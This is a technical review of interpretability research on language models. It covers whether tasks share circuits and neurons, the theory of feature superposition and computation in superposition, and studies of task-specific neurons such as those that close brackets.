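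In this formula, $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in performance on task A, in percentage points, after removing task B's circuit. If performance on addition drops 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 55 points when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is 5 points. The table gives the average gap over the six tasks, both for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks and for circuits made of individual neurons.

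| Model | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

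With EAP-IG, removing another task's heads and blocks did about as much damage to a task as removing its own. With RelP, the average gap between the two was somewhat larger, but only because of the two Gemma models. In the other three models, the gap was close to zero. Neuron circuits had large gaps in every model.

The gaps are near zero partly because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which make up about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B but as much as 41% of a circuit there. In the Gemma models, the circuits contained almost nothing else. A circuit of 24 components out of 234 included nearly all of the 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits were bound to be similar. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contained all 28 MLP blocks, and few abilities are likely to survive without them.

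These results are good evidence that zeroing a circuit of this kind cannot disable just one ability. They are weaker evidence that two tasks use the blocks in the same way, because accuracy cannot fall below zero, and once the damage is severe enough, zeroing any circuit looks equally harmful.

The large Gemma circuits also weaken the random control in the necessity test. When a circuit contains 24 of the 26 blocks, only two remain for the random set, so it cannot be the same size as the circuit.

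### What the circuits share and what they do not

Li and Subramani then split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to each task. This time they required a component to appear in the circuits of all 1,000 examples. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks at least as much as their own, so these components were not a task-specific core. The researchers suggest that they are either noise from the attribution method or relevant to the task but not sufficient on their own.

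Removing the components exclusive to addition, however, reduced the models' accuracy by 95% on addition and by only 25% on the other tasks. A coarse circuit can therefore be specific, at least for a task as unlike the others as arithmetic. In most of the models, the addition circuit was also specific when the researchers kept only the top 1% of components.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and only three were attention heads. Each circuit contained roughly 30 to 45 heads, so most of its heads were not shared by all six tasks. The 14 MLP blocks may be shared for very general reasons, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a more useful form, but nobody has yet analysed what they do.

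The three heads had fairly general roles:

| Head | Attention from the last token |
|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% to the marker that starts the text, whatever the task |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% to the start marker and 39% to the prompt, with a preference for answer labels in multiple-choice tasks |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 74% to the prompt, with much of it on the digits, truth values or names that the task depends on |

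The first head is an "attention sink", which mostly attends to a token that carries no information about the task. A circuit can contain such a head without using it to calculate anything. The head in layer 15 seems to find the important words in several kinds of prompt, a role closer to the reusable operations that Merullo and colleagues described. However, these descriptions rest on 16 prompts per task and show only where the heads attend, not what they write to the residual stream.

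It is harder to say whether tasks use the same layers, because the answer depends on the method used to find the circuits. EAP-IG circuits contained more components from early layers than RelP circuits did. The top 1% of components under EAP-IG were mostly in the early and middle layers. Addition in the Gemma models was again an exception, with its top components mostly in the last few layers.

The two methods also scored components differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same example. The circuits they found for the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had a much higher index of 0.56. A high overlap between two tasks may therefore partly reflect what the method tends to select. Comparisons across tasks are safer when both methods lead to the same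 conclusion, as they do for the large neuron-level gaps.

### Smaller units are more specific

Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 in any model, except between the two versions of the ARC test (0.35 to 0.56). In Gemma 2 2B, a task's neuron circuit contained about 2,200 neurons on average, less than 1% of the total. When a task's own neurons were removed, the model lost all of its accuracy on addition and more than half on the colour questions and the ARC tests. When another task's neurons were removed, it lost between 26% and 31% of its accuracy on these tasks, so even neuron circuits are not entirely separate.

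The drawback of this specificity is that the circuits describe each example badly. Li and Subramani measured reuse, the share of an individual example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. For heads and blocks, the median was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons, it was 3.9% and 4.5%. Most neurons that are important for one sum are important for fewer than half of the others.

The indirect-object task shows that the recurring part can be misleading. Removing the neurons common to most examples left accuracy unchanged. The researchers also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Removing the 256 features that recurred in most sentences had no effect on accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, but removing each sentence's top features made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude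 that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

The hope for such features is that they might combine the consistency of large components with the specificity of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested, they did not:

| Unit | Average reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | 91–100% (range over the tasks) | −0.2% |
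| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Sparse features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Most of the improvement in reuse over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, and removing either kind did similar damage. A dictionary four times as large did not make the feature circuits more consistent.

### A shared algorithm or general machinery?

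Li and Subramani object that earlier studies treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether unrelated tasks need the same components. They found that the EAP-IG circuits for addition and for science questions overlap heavily, even though it is hard to think of an algorithm that both tasks would use.

This objection applies less to the work on GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues compared individual heads and left out the MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's shared core. They also identified what each kind of head did and predicted the effect of changing some of them. The 78% overlap alone would not show whether the tasks share a copying algorithm or only general machinery, but the repair is evidence for a shared algorithm. A further test would be to disable the mover heads on a task that involves no copying. If performance held up, the heads would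 be specific to copying rather than necessary for producing any answer.

The two explanations can also each be true of a different part of the same circuit. For example, a model may use the same MLP blocks to process tokens in every prompt, but use the same mover heads only when it has to copy something. Li and Subramani add that such reuse could help a model generalise by letting it apply the same retrieval step in new contexts.

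### Does sharing a circuit help a model generalise?

If the same parts do the same job in both tasks, a model should perform better when it can reuse a circuit that already works. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers, each written in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

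For each format, the researchers used attribution patching to find the top 1% of units in the MLP blocks. They scored the units by their effect on the model's own answers, right or wrong, because a search based on the right answer could identify a circuit the model does not use. They then compared the circuits for words with the one for digits.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits (Jaccard index) | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
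|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlaps are small but above chance, since two random sets that each contain 1% of the units would have an index of about 0.005. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, but thirteen models are too few to rule out other explanations, such as stronger models having both more overlap and better arithmetic.

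Comparing problems within each model avoids this difficulty. For each problem in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the units in the circuit for digits, a sum they call the loading. In English, higher loading went with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. Models almost always answered incorrectly when the loading was low, and still often did when it was high. Using the circuit for digits thus seems nearly necessary for solving a problem in words, but not sufficient.

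In Llama-3.1-8B, loading explained about as much of the variation in English accuracy as the model's uncertainty about its answer (11.0% against 11.9%), but uncertainty was the better predictor in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the relationship holds, and they do not know what computation the common units perform. When a model processes a problem badly, its attribution scores might also become disorderly, so low loading could accompany a mistake without causing it. To check the link, they patched the actual activations of these units and found that the units' causal effect also predicted correct answers. Measuring loading on a circuit for an unrelated task could show whether the relationship depends on arithmetic units in particular or would hold for any orderly computation.

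The overlap between formats also depends on how many neurons a circuit contains. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the top neurons for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. As the researchers included more neurons, the overlap rose and then fell for all four arithmetic operations. They conclude that the highest-ranked neurons form a small common core, while lower-ranked ones are more specific to one format. If so, the formats will look more separate in a study that keeps many neurons than in one that keeps only the top few.

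### One fact in several kinds of question

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that a model often does not store a fact once and look it up whenever it needs it. This is so even though questions about one fact seem to share more than arithmetic problems in digits and in words, which call for the same calculation. They tested 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six kinds of question, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

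The researchers tracked OLMo-3-7B through 105 checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers published from different stages of training. If the model stored each fact once, a fact it could retrieve for one kind of question should also be available for any other kind it had learned to handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% of cases for a version with 32 billion parameters. They counted a kind of question as learned once the model reliably answered it for a quarter of the facts, so the failures do not simply reflect an inability to handle a format such as multiple choice.

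Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other models for small sets of attention heads and neurons that each supported one fact in one kind of question. They trained a mask to find sets whose removal spoiled the answer and whose activations restored the answer when copied into a prompt without the country's name. Neither change could affect other facts or other kinds of question. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing the sets lowered accuracy on the targeted questions by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on other kinds of question about the same fact and on the same kind of question about other facts.

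This shows that separable parts exist, but the different kinds of question could still rely on a large shared core. The search penalised any part whose removal affected more than its target, so a head or neuron that helped retrieve the capital of France in every kind of question would have been a poor candidate, however important it was. Multiple-choice and other questions that ask the model to judge given answers were also harder to separate from the rest than questions for which it had to produce the answer itself.

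The researchers also tested what happens when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning restored most of the accuracy that the model lost on one kind of question when they removed the parts for that kind. But removing the parts for other kinds of question harmed answers with reasoning more than direct answers. A model that reasons in writing can apparently retrieve a fact through parts it does not use when it answers the same question directly.

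## How can a limited number of neurons serve many tasks?

Each of Li and Subramani's neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B used a little under 1% of the neurons, so if tasks couldn't share neurons, the model would run out of them after little more than a hundred tasks. Feature superposition offers a way around this limit by letting features share neurons. Most of what researchers know about how this could work comes from small networks and mathematical proofs.

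### Nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose a layer's activations have $n$ dimensions and represent $m$ features. Each feature has a direction $w_i$, which is a vector of length 1, and a value $f_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its value:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i w_i$$

A later layer can read feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction:

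$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The second term is interference from the other active features. It disappears if all the directions are perpendicular, but $n$ dimensions have room for only $n$ such directions. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give a lower limit on the largest overlap, known as the Welch bound:

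$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \geq \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}$$

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the limit is about 0.03. If an arrangement reached it, one active feature with a value of 1 would change the reading of any other feature by at most 0.03. Twenty such features could change a reading by 0.6 if their errors all had the same sign. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, so that only a few are active on any one input.

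### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three directions in a plane, 120° apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The dot product of the first two is $1 \times (-0.5) + 0 \times 0.87 = -0.5$, and the other two pairs give the same result. The table shows what happens when active features have a value of 1. The last column shows the values after a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

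| Active features | Activation vector | Three dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and recovers all three values exactly. With two, the right features remain, but at half their strength. With three, the directions cancel and the vector is the same as when no features are active, so no later computation could distinguish the two cases.

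In larger arrangements, some of the interference is positive. The network can remove small positive errors by subtracting a constant before the ReLU, but this also weakens real signals. If it subtracts 0.1, an error of 0.05 becomes 0, while a true value of 1 falls to 0.9.

### When sharing pays off

Shi and colleagues calculate the benefit of having two features share a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If the network stores only the first feature and always guesses 0 for the second, its expected squared error is $p$. If it stores the two features in opposite directions, as $f_1 - f_2$, a ReLU recovers both unless they are active together, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$.

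If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. If each is active on half of inputs ($p = 0.5$), sharing doesn't reduce the error. The reduction depends on the nonlinearity, because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear classifier that performs poorly is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

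Networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained toy models to compress many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. Depending on how sparse and important the features were, the models represented some in their own dimensions and others in shared ones, and left out the rest. The directions of the features that shared dimensions formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions, so each gets two-fifths of a dimension.

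Rotating feature directions can also make neurons polysemantic without any superposition. If two features each align with a different neuron, rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, although the directions remain perpendicular.

The number of features active at once matters more than the number the network can represent. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Garg and colleagues (2026) about a single linear readout that must work for every combination of $k$ active features. The number of dimensions it needs grows roughly with $k^2$ but only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so doubling the number of active features requires about four times as many dimensions. If a prompt that mixes two tasks activates more features than a prompt with one task, performing both in the same forward pass would cause more interference.

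### Computing the AND of every pair

A layer stores features and also has to compute new ones from them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study this computation using the logical AND of two features, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. For example, a network might use AND to combine "the text is in French" with "the text is about a bridge".

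One neuron can compute one AND as $\text{ReLU}(b_1 + b_2 - 1)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two features. Computing every pair this way takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues need far fewer when $m$ is large enough, because they spread each AND over many neurons:

1. Connect each neuron to a random selection of the features, always with a weight of 1.
2. Subtract 1 from each neuron's input and apply a ReLU, so that the neuron is active only if at least two of its features are.
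3. To read the AND of two features, average all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and that each neuron connects to each feature with a probability of 10%. A neuron then connects to about 100 features and takes part in about 4,950 different ANDs. About 100 neurons connect to both A and B, and the table shows their typical average.

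| Active features | What the 100 neurons for A and B do | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | all output 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 90 output 1, and the 10 that also connect to C output 2 | 1.1 |
| A and C | the 10 that also connect to C output 1 | 0.1 |
| C and D | the one that also connects to C and D outputs 1 | 0.01 |

A cut-off at 0.5 gives the right answer every time. The method depends on sparsity, because each additional active feature makes more of these neurons give a misleading output.

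The example describes the typical pair, but Hänni and colleagues prove that the method works for every pair at once, which takes more neurons. If each input feature has its own input line, the number of neurons grows with $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed. This grows very slowly for huge $m$, but it is not a practical estimate. Shi and colleagues point out that $(\log_2 m)^8$ is already about 25 billion for a million features. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies that by 100, to 2.5 trillion, more than the 500 billion needed to give each pair its own neuron.

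If the input features are themselves in superposition, the network must first read them from overlapping directions. Hänni and colleagues show that about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons are then enough for a fixed error, up to logarithmic factors. For deep networks that compute many layers of logical operations in a row, their theorems give a larger number, about $m^{2/3}$, which is the one quoted in their abstract. Small errors from one layer would grow in the next, so they add a correction layer after each step that rounds values close to a whole number. For a million features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two results give 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. The proof for deep networks is only a sketch, and it allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs.

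### How many features can a layer compute?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, approach the question from the other side and prove a minimum number of neurons. They consider a network design that can compute any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs, depending on its weights. The number of possible lists determines how much information the weights must hold:

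- The same $m'$ ANDs can appear in $m'!$ different orders, and each order requires different weights.
- Picking out one order takes $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which grows like $m' \log m'$. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits.
- A layer with $n$ neurons and $n$ inputs has $n^2$ weights. If the network has a fixed number of such layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, it can hold on the order of $n^2$ bits.

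The number of neurons must therefore be at least on the order of

$$n \sim \sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

A network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Adler and Shavit prove that this limit holds even for networks that make some mistakes, whatever their activation function.

The table compares this minimum with other cases for $m' = 1{,}000{,}000$. It uses base-2 logarithms and ignores constants, so the actual values could be several times larger or smaller.

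| What the network does with a million features | Formula | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Stores them, with only a few active at once | $\log m'$ | 20 |
| Computes them, theoretical minimum | $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ | 4,500 |
| Computes them, Adler and Shavit's own design | $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ | 20,000 |
| Computes them with one neuron each | $m'$ | 1,000,000 |

Computing features thus takes far more neurons than storing them, but still far fewer than one neuron per feature. In Adler and Shavit's design, each output gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed into that set. An input that contributes to many outputs (more than about 32 out of a million) gets a reusable set of its own instead. The design assumes that at most two inputs are active. With $v$ active inputs, it needs about $v\,2^v \log m$ times as many neurons, and $v\,2^v$ alone exceeds 10,000 when $v$ is 10.

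The minimum applies to a design that must be able to handle any list of ANDs, and one particular function can need far fewer neurons. For example, the design of Hänni and colleagues computes about $m^2/2$ ANDs with roughly $\sqrt{m}$ neurons, which is close to the fourth root of the number of ANDs rather than the square root. According to Shi and colleagues, the two results are about different problems. Computing the AND of every pair is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order.

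### Attention heads that share two tasks

Attention heads, like neurons, can be in short supply. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* gave a small model 40 examples with six input numbers each and trained it to predict two outputs. The first output depended on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6. When the model had only three heads, it shared heads between the two regressions.

In this model, a good solution for one regression uses two heads with opposite roles. One head gives more weight to examples that resemble the query, while the other gives more weight to examples that don't, and the model subtracts the second head's result from the first's. If $s_\ell$ is the similarity between example $\ell$ and the query, $\bar s$ is the average similarity, $L$ is the number of examples and $\omega$ is a small number, the difference between the two weights is approximately

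$$\frac{2\omega}{L}\,(s_\ell - \bar s)$$

Each example's influence is proportional to how far its similarity is above or below the average. This is close to one step of gradient descent, a standard way to fit a regression.

Two regressions would therefore need four heads to remain separate. The researchers trained models with one to four heads:

| Heads | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | one predictor that gives most weight to inputs 3 and 4, which both tasks use |
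| 2 | one opposing pair, also with most weight on inputs 3 and 4 |
| 3 | a different arrangement from run to run, including a head that serves both tasks with opposite signs |
| 4 | one opposing pair per task, each using only the inputs its task needs |

With three heads, the model still performed two effectively separate regressions, even though they shared a head. Ablating the shared head should still damage both tasks. The variation between runs suggests that capacity alone doesn't determine which parts a network shares.

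### What training actually finds

Training may not produce these designs, or the transformer that Xiong and colleagues built by hand. However, Shi and colleagues describe a few small trained networks that do compute with shared neurons. In one experiment, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. A separate circuit for each feature would need two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. The network instead shared its neurons between features and used some of them to cancel the unwanted effects of others.

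Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained two-layer networks on formulas made of ANDs. The signs of the trained weights showed the pattern from Adler and Shavit's design, in which both inputs that determine an output feed into the same set of neurons. This is good evidence that training can discover the technique, though only on a task very similar to the one in the theory.

Experiments on another task show how easily researchers can misread such networks. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower error than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the target. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.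 Each of their curves comes from a single training run, and they could not fully explain the original network.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the corrected task. A network trained to minimize the usual squared error handled half of the 100 features and ignored the rest. One trained to minimize the fourth power of the error handled all 100 by spreading each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

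The choice of error measure matters because a fourth power gives a few large mistakes much more weight than many small ones, so ignoring a feature adds a lot to the error. Language models use a different measure, based on the probability of the right token, so we can't tell from these experiments which solution a language model will learn.

An untrained network can appear to compute in superposition. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights contains the AND of every pair of inputs in a linearly readable form. A researcher could therefore find such a feature in a language model even if no later layer uses it. Interventions are needed to test whether the model uses the feature. For example, Li, Campbell and colleagues could read task information at many tokens but could transfer it from only a few.

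The evidence from large language models is less direct. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Liu and colleagues (2025) that predicts a network's loss is inversely proportional to its width when the network represents many features in strong superposition. In open language models, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. However, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the final matrix, so their result gives little evidence about neurons in the inner layers. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover overlapping features from those layers.

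### From logical operations to language tasks

These theorems don't give the number of tasks a language model can perform. For a layer with 10,000 neurons, $n^2/\log n$ is about 7.5 million features, but nobody knows how many features translation or arithmetic needs, or how many the two share. The proofs also assume that features are either on or off and rarely active. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may take continuous values and that many may be active more often. Some concepts in language models occupy several dimensions or a curved surface instead of a single direction.

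Features that rarely occur together can share directions with little interference. This principle of sparsity may also apply to whole tasks. Most prompts don't involve both French verbs and long addition, for example. If the features for these two tasks are seldom active together, the same neurons could serve both without much interference.

Such sharing would be hard to detect by comparing circuits. In the invented network with 10,000 neurons, each feature connects to about 1,000 neurons, and two features have about 100 in common, which is a Jaccard index of only 0.05 even though every neuron serves about 100 features. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits also overlapped very little for most pairs of tasks. This would happen whether each task had its own neurons or every neuron served many tasks in different combinations.

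## Do individual neurons belong to particular tasks?

The overlap between circuits cannot show whether each neuron belongs to one task, so researchers have also studied individual neurons. Some find the neurons that matter most to one task and test what the model can do without them. Others start with a neuron instead of a task and study what makes it respond.

### Selecting a task's neurons

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, use attribution patching to estimate how much setting a neuron's output to zero would change the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the right tokens a high probability. They score each neuron by the size of the estimated change and call the top 10% for each task "task-specific".

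They used six classification datasets, such as judging whether a review is positive, and six that require writing, such as summarising news. In one test, they disabled a task's neurons in a model they had already fine-tuned on several tasks. In another, they started from the original model and trained only the selected neurons. The table gives the averages for Llama-2 7B. Rouge-L measures how closely a text matches a reference answer.

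| Model | Classification (accuracy) | Writing (Rouge-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, intact | 87.7 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned, without a random 10% | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuned, without the task's 10% | 76.0 | 32.0 |
| Original | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Original, after training a random 10% | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| Original, after training the task's 10% | 83.2 | 37.0 |

The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones, and a second model, Bloom 7B, gave similar results. But the fine-tuned model kept most of its accuracy without them, so other neurons also support the task. The training result is weaker evidence about where an ability is located, although it looks more dramatic. The score is higher for neurons whose output strongly affects the loss, and training should work well on such neurons whether or not the model already used them for the task.

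Leng and Xiong also disabled each task's neurons while the model performed other tasks of the same type. The damage was greatest on the neurons' own task, so the neurons are specific in a relative sense. But some neurons must be on more than one task's list, because twelve lists that each contain 10% of the neurons add up to 120%.

### Overlap and transfer between tasks

If two tasks share neurons, training on one might improve the other. Leng and Xiong tested this by training selected neurons on three classification tasks and measuring accuracy on three others. As they raised the share of neurons selected from 10% to 100%, the neuron overlap between the two groups of tasks rose from 20.8% to 100%, and accuracy on the other three tasks improved.

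This experiment cannot separate the effect of overlap from the effect of training more of the model. Overlap must be 100% when every neuron is on every list. Even the 20.8% overlap may not be far above chance, since each group combines three lists. Random lists would give 5% to 16% overlap, depending on how much the lists within each group coincide.

The researchers therefore ran a control in which they always trained 10% of the neurons but varied how many came from the new tasks' lists. Accuracy rose from 80.2% at 10% overlap to 82.2% at full overlap. The original model averaged about 52% on these three tasks, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on similar tasks, whichever neurons they trained. Overlap had a small but consistent effect across their experiments.

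Overlap between neurons is also not enough for transfer between tasks. Training on classification did not improve writing, even when the neurons for the two tasks overlapped by more than 80%.

Leng and Xiong then trained a model on four tasks in succession, updating only the current task's neurons each time. At the end, its average accuracy on all four was 71.3%, compared with 47.1% when they updated the whole model and 77.2% when they trained a separate model for each task. Restricting updates in this way seems to reduce forgetting. But they did not compare it with updating a different random set of neurons for each task, which might also have preserved accuracy on earlier tasks.

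### Neurons shared by ten languages

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same question in every language, rather than starting from the neurons that matter to one task. They gave the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B each question in ten languages and recorded which neurons had a positive activation at the last token. They called a neuron "all-shared" if it was active in all ten languages, "partial-shared" if active in several, "specific" if active in one, and "non-activated" if active in none.

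In one task, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or inconclusive given another statement. The researchers set each group of neurons to zero in turn.

| Neurons disabled | Share of all neurons | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in German | Accuracy in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8% | 41.8% | 34.9% |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Partial-shared | 10.30% | 52.9% | 40.4% | 36.1% |
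| Specific | 3.12% | 53.7% | 41.7% | 35.3% |
| Non-activated | 76.73% | 36.6% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| Random | 15% | 53.1% | 41.8% | 33.8% |

The paper highlights the 91.6% loss in German, and accuracy in Turkish fell even further. These neurons are evidently important, but they may not be specific to reasoning about statements. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, so a model that scores 3.5% has probably stopped giving any of them, which suggests general damage.

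The random control is also too weak. Most neurons were inactive on a given question, so a random set contains mostly neurons that contribute little, whereas every all-shared neuron is active by definition. A fairer control would disable other neurons with equally strong activations. On a second task, where the model had to answer questions using a fact given in English, disabling even a random 5% of neurons reduced accuracy in Russian from 30.6% to 0.8%.

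Almost no neuron kept the same label across all the questions in a task, even when every question asked for the capital of a country. An "all-shared" neuron is therefore one that responded in every language to a particular question, and it may respond differently to the next question. Related languages did not share more neurons than unrelated ones. In the upper layers, German shared about as many with Chinese as with French.

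### Active, important and exclusive

A neuron can be active on a task without affecting the answer, because later layers may not use what it adds to the residual stream. It can also be important to one task and have exactly the same effect in others. For example, a neuron that makes "true" and "false" more likely would matter for judging statements, for Boolean logic and for many exam questions, and it would have a high attribution score on all three.

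To show that a neuron is exclusive to one task, researchers would have to disable it and find no effect on a wide range of other tasks. They can test only so many tasks, so any claim of exclusivity is provisional. Comparisons between tasks have so far found differences of degree. In Li and Subramani's experiments, for instance, removing one task's neurons harmed that task most but also harmed the others.

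### Closing brackets

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how one neuron can help with more than one task. The researchers tested seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on the simple skill of closing the brackets in a line of code. After "print(str(str(571", the right continuation is ")))". The models have a separate token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so the researchers treated these as four sub-tasks. All the models were perfect with one or two brackets, but the GPT-2 models always failed with four.

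The researchers multiplied the output of each attention head and neuron by the model's final matrix to see which of the four tokens it favoured. They counted a head or neuron as reliable on a sub-task if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time. The table shows how many were reliable on one or more sub-tasks.

| Model | Heads: one sub-task | Heads: two or more | Neurons: one sub-task | Neurons: two |
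|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 1 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 4 | 626 | 3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 27 | 7 | 852 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18 | 2 | 391 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 4 | 1,893 | 2 |

No neuron was reliable on more than two sub-tasks, because each neuron can favour only two tokens. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, and the final matrix converts that vector into a fixed ranking of the tokens. A positive activation favours the token at the top of the ranking, while a negative one reverses the ranking and favours the token at the bottom.

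In models such as CodeLlama, the activation can be strongly negative because it is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The second factor can have either sign.

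Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama can promote tokens at either end of its ranking. The token for one closing bracket is near the bottom, and the tokens for three and four are near the top. The neuron's average activation was −1.04 on prompts that needed one bracket and 1.29 on prompts that needed four, so it favoured the right token in both cases. But when it promotes four brackets, it also promotes three, which is often the wrong answer. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion.

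I don't think the table is evidence that hundreds of neurons have specialised in one number of brackets. A neuron that promoted a single closing bracket on every prompt would score 100% on one sub-task and 0% on the other three, without responding to the number of open brackets. The researchers' second analysis supports this caution. They checked whether heads and neurons promoted a token only when it was the right answer, and found none that did so with high precision.

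### When unreliable parts outweigh reliable ones

The researchers argue that the models fail because many unreliable parts outweigh a few reliable ones, rather than because they lack a way to find the answer. In CodeLlama, one attention head favoured the right token almost 100% of the time across the four sub-tasks, while the full model averaged 96%.

To test the explanation, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on prompts that needed three or four brackets. Amplifying the heads' existing outputs was enough to produce the right answer, so the information must already have been in the model.

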